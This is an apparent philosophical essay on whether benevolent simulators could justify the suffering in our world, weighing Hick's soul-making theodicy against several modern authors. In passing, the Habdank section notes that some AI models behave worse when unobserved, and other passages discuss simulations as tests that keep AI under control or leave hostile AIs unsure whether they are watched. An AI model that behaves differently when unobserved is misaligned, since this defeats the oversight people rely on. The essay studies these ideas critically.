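1. Only collaborative and cooperative civilisations can make simulations.
2. Such civilisations will be benevolent, and their moral circle (the set of beings whose interests they take into account) will most likely have grown to include conscious simulated beings.
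3. Benevolent simulators will most likely not inflict widespread suffering on simulated beings.

Since our world does contain widespread suffering, Facal concludes that we probably do not live in a simulation.

He spends most of his effort on the second premise, arguing that malevolent beings could not cooperate for long and that concern for others spreads as cooperation does. He cites the abolition of slavery and torture, votes for women, and the beginnings of animal rights. The trend is real, but concern for people you work with is different from concern for beings who have nothing to offer you. People cooperate efficiently to run factory farms, and simulated people would be at least as much in their simulators' power as farm animals are in ours. Many advanced civilisations might still be kind, but it is less clear that nearly all of them would be.

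Hick would object to the third premise, because he thinks a benevolent creator could have reason to make a world with a great deal of suffering. Facal does not consider this objection, but he answers three others. The first is that simulators might be unable to intervene once the simulation is running. He replies that decent simulators would build in an automatic stop, though he admits that our suffering may not have reached the level that would trigger it. The second is that a single malevolent person might have made our world. He replies that one person would lack the resources, but that depends on how scarce the computers are. On Bostrom's figures, a single planet-sized computer could run our history about a million times a second. The third is that our suffering might bring great benefits to the simulators' own world. Facal replies that they could have used inhabitants who weren't conscious.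 He adds that all such stories make the simulation hypothesis more complicated and therefore less probable, and he could say the same about a story in which the suffering is good for the people who suffer.

Facal also describes the suffering ambiguously. In the third premise it is "widespread", but elsewhere he calls it pointless or useless. If he means any widespread suffering, the premise is false if Hick is right. Benevolent simulators would certainly avoid useless suffering, but Facal has to show that some of ours is useless to them, and Hick argues that even suffering that does nobody any good may be an unavoidable part of a soul-making world. Facal could make a good case from infants who die in pain and animals that burn in forest fires, but he needs to argue for it.

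### The simulators who remain

Turchin and colleagues point out that if Facal is right and kind simulators refuse to make worlds like ours, indifferent and cruel ones remain. If simulated worlds still far outnumber unsimulated ones, we are probably in a simulation run by someone who does not care much about us. In their illustration, the chance that we are simulated falls only from 99.999% to 99.9%. They also argue that the simulators need not be our descendants, so better human morality would not be enough, and almost every civilisation able to build simulations would have to refuse to make worlds like ours.

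The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks badly of any simulators there may be. In *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation* (2024), he replies to Chalmers's book *Reality+* (2022). Chalmers puts the chance that we are simulated at at least 25% or so, but thinks this would not be much of a loss if the simulation were large and stable, because we would still have real relationships and accomplishments. Schwitzgebel puts the chance at 0.1% to 1% and thinks being simulated would be very bad news.

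Schwitzgebel argues that the simulators either cannot prevent the evils in our world or prefer not to. If they can't even give Hitler a heart attack, they have made a terrible design mistake, since a world with billions of people who can suffer ought to have a good user interface. He thinks it more likely that they could intervene but don't want to. The world's badness would then reflect "intentional cruelty or callous disregard". This would be worse than living in an unsimulated world with the same amount of suffering, just as a child's death from neglect is worse than one from an unforeseeable accident.

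Schwitzgebel briefly considers a soul-making reply. He says nobody who looked at the world without already assuming a good creator would conclude that "every human agony serves a great soul-building purpose". Hick would agree, since he never claimed that every agony does. But Schwitzgebel is right that simulators don't get the benefit of the doubt that believers give God. A believer who has other grounds for trusting God can accept that some evils have reasons we don't know. With simulators, we have little to go on except the world they made and guesses, like Facal's, about what advanced civilisations value.

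### If soul-making persuades some of them

Hick's argument could still make a large difference if even a few kind simulators accepted it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for one unsimulated world there would be 1,000 simulated ones with the same population, and that kind simulators would run 990 of them and indifferent simulators the other 10.

| What the kind simulators do | Simulated worlds | Chance that we are simulated | Chance that our simulator, if we have one, is kind |
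|---|---|---|---|
| They run all 990 | 1,000 | 1,000/1,001 (99.9%) | 990/1,000 (99%) |
| They all refuse | 10 | 10/11 (91%) | 0% |
| Soul-making persuades a tenth of them | 109 | 109/110 (99%) | 99/109 (91%) |

If all the kind simulators refuse, the chance that we are simulated hardly falls, as Turchin and colleagues would expect, but any simulator we have is certain to be indifferent. If a tenth of them go ahead, our simulator is probably kind. Even 11 of the 990 kind worlds would outnumber the 10 indifferent ones. So Facal's third premise can be true of the great majority of benevolent simulators and still be little evidence about ours.

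The example assumes that simulated people are conscious, that we have no other evidence about which kind of world we are in, and that most potential simulators are kind. If 990 of the worlds belonged to indifferent simulators and 10 to kind ones, persuading a tenth of the kind ones would add only one world. "Kind" describes the simulators' motives, so kind simulators could still harm us by mistakenly accepting Hick's argument.

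The most doubtful assumption is that kind simulators who accepted the argument would make a world like this one. Cutter and Swenson observe that our world is not like a well-designed video game, whose challenges suit the player's needs and level of development. Even if hardship has to look pointless for people to feel compassion, as Hick thinks, simulators could surely achieve this with fewer dying infants. Suppose only one in a hundred of the 99 kind worlds contained as much apparently useless suffering as ours, while all 10 indifferent ones did. That would leave about one kind world alongside the 10 indifferent ones, and the chance that our simulator was kind would fall from 91% to about 9%.

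## Worlds run to train or test minds

Kind simulators who found Hick's argument convincing would still need a reason to make this world rather than a gentler one. Several writers have suggested that they might want to train or test minds. A training simulation is meant to change the minds inside it so that the simulators can use those minds, or something learned from them, elsewhere. A testing simulation is meant to reveal what the minds are already like. Hick's world resembles a training simulation, and his justification for it does not apply to a test.

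### Hard lives that create new people

The blogger Philosophy Bear asks whether good people could have simulated our world, where a good person is just someone who doesn't cause substantial harm without a strong enough justification. In the least demanding defence, written as a dialogue, a simulator tells one of her subjects that she would lose her limited budget if she spent it on blissful lives, and that the alternative to this life was no life at all. She has also made sure that every life in the simulation is worth living, if necessary by adding an afterlife. We wouldn't accept this defence from parents. A couple who have a child because they need help on the farm can't excuse beating the child by saying that her life is still worth living and that they would otherwise not have had her.

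In another version, the simulators act for our good. They want as much happiness as possible, but also variety, so two identical happy people count for about as much as one. Philosophy Bear calls this "diversity utilitarianism". Such simulators would begin with people who grow up in utopias. Once they had created all the sufficiently different people that utopias can produce, they would create people who grow up in harder worlds and move them to a pleasant afterlife when they died. They may be unable to skip the hardship, because simulating a life may be the only feasible way to produce the personality and memories that come from living it.

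Philosophy Bear is responding to Chalmers and never mentions Hick. The idea is closer to Keats's than to Hick's, since the hardship gives people an identity and not necessarily a good character. Keats's argument leaves a gap, because pleasures could also make people different from one another. In Philosophy Bear's scenario, hardship is needed because the simulators have already used up the pleasant lives.

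The simulators probably would not run out of happy lives, though. Philosophy Bear uses Chalmers's estimate that a kilogram of matter could simulate a hundred years of life for 10 billion people, and puts the mass of our galaxy at about 10⁴⁰ kilograms, which would be enough for 10⁵⁰ lives. Whether simulators could use up the happy lives then depends on how different two lives must be to count as distinct, which nobody knows how to measure. But if happy lives could differ in just 167 independent yes-or-no respects, there would already be more than 10⁵⁰ combinations. The simulators would run out only if small differences hardly counted, and in that case much of our world's suffering would be no use to them either, since millions of small children, for example, have died of malaria in much the same way.

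The resurrection version comes from the nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, who thought humanity should bring back everyone who had ever died. Simulators who agreed with him would have only partial records of the past, so they would need a vast number of attempts to be sure of a good likeness of everyone. Our suffering would be "in a strange sense, formative", because without it the simulators would bring back somebody else. Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, expects a benevolent superintelligence to do something similar at the request of the bereaved, and to work back through history as each resurrected person asks for their own lost relatives.

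This plan involves a great deal of new suffering. Each failed attempt to recreate someone's lost grandmother creates a different person who lives through a hard life, and good simulators would owe that person an afterlife too. If they can switch off experience during intense pain and leave only the memory, as Turchin and colleagues suggest, they could bring the grandmother back without making anyone go through the worst of her life again.

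Philosophy Bear also suggests that we may have agreed to enter a world with evil in it, perhaps because evil is essential to our development, or that we would agree if someone explained the reasons. If we did agree, it is unclear whether the person who agreed was the same person who now lives the life. Actual consent also fits badly with the diversity version, because if living this life is what creates a person, nobody existed beforehand to agree to it. Hypothetical consent avoids both problems, but it requires the simulator to guess whether a dying infant would have agreed, and the simulator has an interest in guessing yes.

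### A training world for AI systems to believe in

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes "Simulation Theology", a worldview for AI systems in which our world is a training simulation. He doesn't claim that it is one. Some AI models behave worse when they think nobody is watching, and Habdank hopes that a model would behave well all the time if it took seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation run for humanity's sake. In such a simulation, harming people might lead the creator to end it, and the AI with it. Even an AI that was unsure of this would have reason not to harm people if what it stood to lose, multiplied by the probability of losing it, was greater than what it would gain from the harm.

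Habdank reports no experiments, but he proposes comparing models trained on the whole worldview with others trained on parts of it, on plain rules for the same behaviour, or on an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to safety. He also thinks developers should tell the AI that they constructed the worldview and that it is an unproven hypothesis, since presenting it as fact would be a "noble lie".

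Simulation Theology is modeled on the way engineers train robots. They run thousands of virtual robots at once, and after each attempt at a task a computer calculates small adjustments to a neural network that all the robots share. When the network performs well enough, the engineers install it in physical robots. In this worldview, each human life is one such attempt, and the shared network collects what humanity learns. The creator wants to send the trained minds on missions so distant that nobody could give them instructions in time, so they must make their own decisions while remaining devoted to the mission.

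The first version of the paper was ambiguous about whether individual people leave the simulation. It mentioned bodies "awaiting them in base reality", but it also said that the creator transfers our "aggregate collective mind". The current version describes a network that may receive bodies unlike ours, so a person would survive only as her contribution to that network.

The creator can't skip the training, because training is how it finds the right settings for the network. Habdank's creator knows the simulation's present state but not its future, so it can't know in advance what people will freely choose. But once the creator has one good network, it can make as many copies as it likes, so any further training needs a different justification.

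Habdank includes "resilience under adversity" among the traits the creator wants. He doesn't argue that people can acquire it only through adversity, but one possible reason is that a network adapts to its training, and if nothing goes wrong in training, it never learns what to do when something does. He does make a similar argument about disability. Engineers vary the mass and other properties of virtual robots so that what the network learns will also work in real ones. A network that might be given unfamiliar bodies would likewise need experience from lives at every level of ability.

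The comparison with robots also shows how little suffering this justifies. A virtual robot can learn to walk by falling over thousands of times, and presumably none of the falls hurts. Training requires only failure and a signal that marks it as failure. Cannell thinks that suffering in a broad sense may be universal, because any intelligent agent will prefer some states to others, but that human and animal pain seems to go well beyond such preferences. Some people kill themselves to escape it, which makes no sense for an agent whose only goal is to increase its own power to act. A trainer's need for adversity therefore explains setbacks and disappointments at most, and does not explain agony.

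Habdank's creator stays out of view for a reason that resembles Hick's epistemic distance, which leaves people free to love God. The creator needs devotion that will last when the trained minds are far away and alone, and devotion that depends on pressure would not. Both want something they cannot get by force, but Hick's God wants a relationship for its own sake, while Habdank's creator wants reliable workers. The AI, by contrast, is supposed to believe that the creator is always watching. Habdank concedes that an AI restrained only by fear would behave well only while it believed the threat, so he wants concern for human flourishing to be its main motive and the threat to be a backstop.

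An AI that believed all this might excuse human suffering as useful training data, or create more of it. Habdank replies that such an AI "may neither add to it nor withhold relief on its account". No AI can know what the creator is aiming at or will tolerate, so the harm it can see takes precedence over any training value the suffering might have. Habdank's answer is simpler than Hick's argument about compassion and, for an AI, probably safer. But it doesn't defend the creator, who does know what the suffering is for.

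Another objection is that Simulation Theology treats people merely as sources of data. Habdank answers that we should judge the AI's conduct by ordinary ethics, and that within the worldview the AI may not coerce or manipulate people because this would spoil the data. The rule against coercion and manipulation protects people only from harms that spoil the data, so such a creator would accept a disease that coerced nobody and from which the network learned a great deal. Habdank does not cite Hick, but he observes that his worldview is close to many religious traditions in having a creator who gives the world its purpose and hopes for a devotion that only free people can give.

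### Worlds run as tests

Cannell proposes that developers test designs for advanced AI in simulated worlds before releasing any of them. The proposal comes from engineering, not from Hick. The AI agents would grow up in worlds without modern technology, probably fantasy worlds with magic, and would have to cooperate and compete to survive. In one final scenario, the most powerful agent must choose between dying so that all the others can live again and keeping permanent power while they stay dead. Human judges would score how altruistic the agents are. The agents would be born and die in the simulation, and if a design looks dangerous enough, its score may be the only thing that leaves.

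Such agents learn and mature, and Cannell even expects them to start out selfish. But the judges want to know whether a design reliably produces altruistic minds, so the character any particular agent has developed may be of no further use to them.

A tester has a different reason to hide. If agents think that life is a test with a reward afterwards, even selfish ones will behave well, and the tester will learn little. Cannell therefore wants worlds where people don't believe in divine judgement, or where the gods judge something unrelated to altruism. By this standard our world seems "perhaps poorly designed", because people keep coming to believe in a judgement after death. Hick's God also hides but hopes that people will find him, so Hick can welcome these beliefs. Their recurrence is weak evidence that nobody is testing our altruism.

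Turchin and colleagues guess that future AIs would need few simulations to generate training data, because each would produce so much. They think there could be trillions of simulations of how advanced AI first arose, partly because these would make hostile AIs unsure whether they were inside one. If so, we are much less likely to be in a world run for training than in one run to study or deceive an AI, where our development would hardly matter.

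### Hick's premises in a simulator's hands

Some of Hick's five premises carry over to a simulator better than others.

| Hick's premise | A simulator who trains minds | A simulator who tests minds |
|---|---|---|
| People start out immature | Needs this, unless there is already a trained mind to copy | Could just as well start with adults |
| God is not evident to them | Should hide if the minds must later behave well unsupervised | Must hide, since anyone who suspects a test may act differently |
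| Goodness won through struggle is worth more | Needs the minds to become good, and needn't care how | Wants to know whether they are good, and needn't care how they became so |
| Such goodness requires real danger and hardship | Needs setbacks that teach, which may not have to hurt much | Needs situations that seem real to the minds under test |
| Everyone reaches an unending good after death | Can give a further life to the minds it keeps, though probably not an endless one | Has no use for the minds afterwards, and would have to keep them out of kindness |

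The third premise makes the biggest difference. By Hick's standard, a copy of a finished saint would have only ready-made virtue, yet a trainer who wanted good workers would gladly use the copy. A simulator could share Hick's view of virtue, but it wouldn't have to share it to want to train minds.

The fourth premise also changes, because a simulator can point to a practical obstacle. For example, nobody may know how to produce a brave mind without exposing it to danger. This excuse is weaker than it sounds, because a simulator who can't train minds without torturing them can decide not to train them.

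In *Theological Implications of the Simulation Argument*, Steinhart (2010) explicitly borrows from Hick, but only for the fifth premise. He supposes that our simulators are also simulated, and so on through ever more powerful levels. The computer that runs our world could record each life, and after a person dies, the simulators could recreate them in another simulation or in their own world. This could happen again at the next level. Steinhart compares this to Hick's series of lives in different worlds.

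Steinhart, however, appeals to "interestingness" rather than soul-making to explain why anyone would simulate a world like ours. He thinks simulators would value complexity, knowledge and drama, which he groups under that term, and would be more likely to preserve the records of interesting people. This would undermine Hick's theodicy, which depends on God abandoning nobody, because a child who dies at two has rarely had time to become interesting and so would be less likely to be preserved.

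### One child's death in four worlds

Suppose that a four-year-old girl dies of leukaemia after months of pain, while her parents and nurses look after her.

In Hick's world, she goes on to further lives until she is complete, and then enjoys an unending good. Her parents and nurses have a chance to show courage and compassion, and they too go on to further lives. She benefits from the scheme as a whole, but not necessarily from her illness, which Hick can defend only as a by-product of dependable laws.

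Now suppose that she is in a training simulation, and that the simulators later transfer her mind to another world. She benefits if she survives the transfer as the same person and has a good life afterwards. If the simulators only want her to explore distant stars for them, whether that life is good depends largely on whether she would enjoy exploring. It is also hard to see why a trainer would let her die at four, when she has learned very little. A trainer who wanted to develop her abilities would do better to cure her and let her grow up.

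In a third world, the simulators keep only a pooled network. Her fear, her parents' exhaustion and the nurses' patience all adjust it slightly, and then her own mind is gone. Whoever uses the network benefits, and perhaps so do the later minds that run on it, but she doesn't, so this world breaks the victim-centred constraint. A network that has learned from a million sick children is not any of those children and cannot enjoy anything on their behalf, even if she lives on in it in the way that people say the dead live on in their influence on others.

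In the fourth world, the simulators want to know whether a certain design of mind stays kind under strain. The nurses have that design. The simulators watch them for several months, record a score and delete everyone. People outside the simulation benefit, because they learn whether it is safe to release such minds. The child gains nothing, and neither do the nurses, however well they behave. The child's pain wasn't needed for the test, because the simulators would have learned just as much about the nurses from an unconscious figure that cried in the same way.

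Soul-making justifies hardship by what people become through it, but a test can succeed without improving anybody. If the nurses become more patient during the test, that is a side effect, and it may make the score harder to interpret. Keeping everyone afterwards and giving them happy lives would be much kinder than deleting them. But that would compensate them for the test, and the reason for running it would still be the safety of people outside. The simulators would have to defend the test as we defend dangerous medical research, by showing that the knowledge is important, that they can't get it in a less harmful way, and that they are treating the subjects fairly.

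### What it would permit

*Do simulated lives matter?*, a chapter of Chalmers's *Reality+*, discusses when it is permissible to create or end a simulation. If people one day run simulations containing minds that can suffer, Hick's argument would give them some permission to include hardship. They could let the minds fail, disappoint one another and lose things they cared about, provided that this helped those minds to grow and that nothing gentler would do as well. Before starting, they would also have to secure a good future for every mind, including any that the hardship broke. The argument would not permit them to switch off a world because it had served its purpose, or to leave a mind in agony that they could relieve without spoiling anyone's development. Hick argues that God would have nowhere to stop if he began relieving such suffering, but people running a simulation could set a limit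 on pain.

Cannell suggests that developers running simulated tests could do some of this. They could perhaps avoid or fake much of the pain, and store every agent that matters morally until it could be brought back. Storage would cost an estimated $100 a year or so for each mind, and running a human-like mind might eventually cost only about $10 a year in electricity. Cannell calls these "low cost concessions", and thinks that for now the danger of losing control of AI matters more than what we owe to the minds in the tests. That may be a good reason to run the tests, but it is self-defence, and developers who relied on it could not also claim to be acting for the benefit of the minds they tested.

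Some of Habdank's proposed experiments would threaten AI models or put them under sustained pressure. He wants researchers to do this no more than the result requires. But he notes that the researchers themselves decide how much that is and have an interest in the hypothesis succeeding, so he recommends outside review. Simulators who believed in soul-making would need such a review even more, because they would be judging how much suffering was good for other people without suffering themselves, and those people would have no way to complain.

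Consent would be a better safeguard if it were possible. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* suggests that testing in a simulation could sometimes make it easier for participants to consent, or expose them to less suffering, than testing outside one. But people who know they are in a test may behave differently. Someone who already existed could agree in advance and have the memory of it removed for the duration of the test. The agents in Cannell's proposed tests couldn't do this, because they would all begin their lives inside the simulation.
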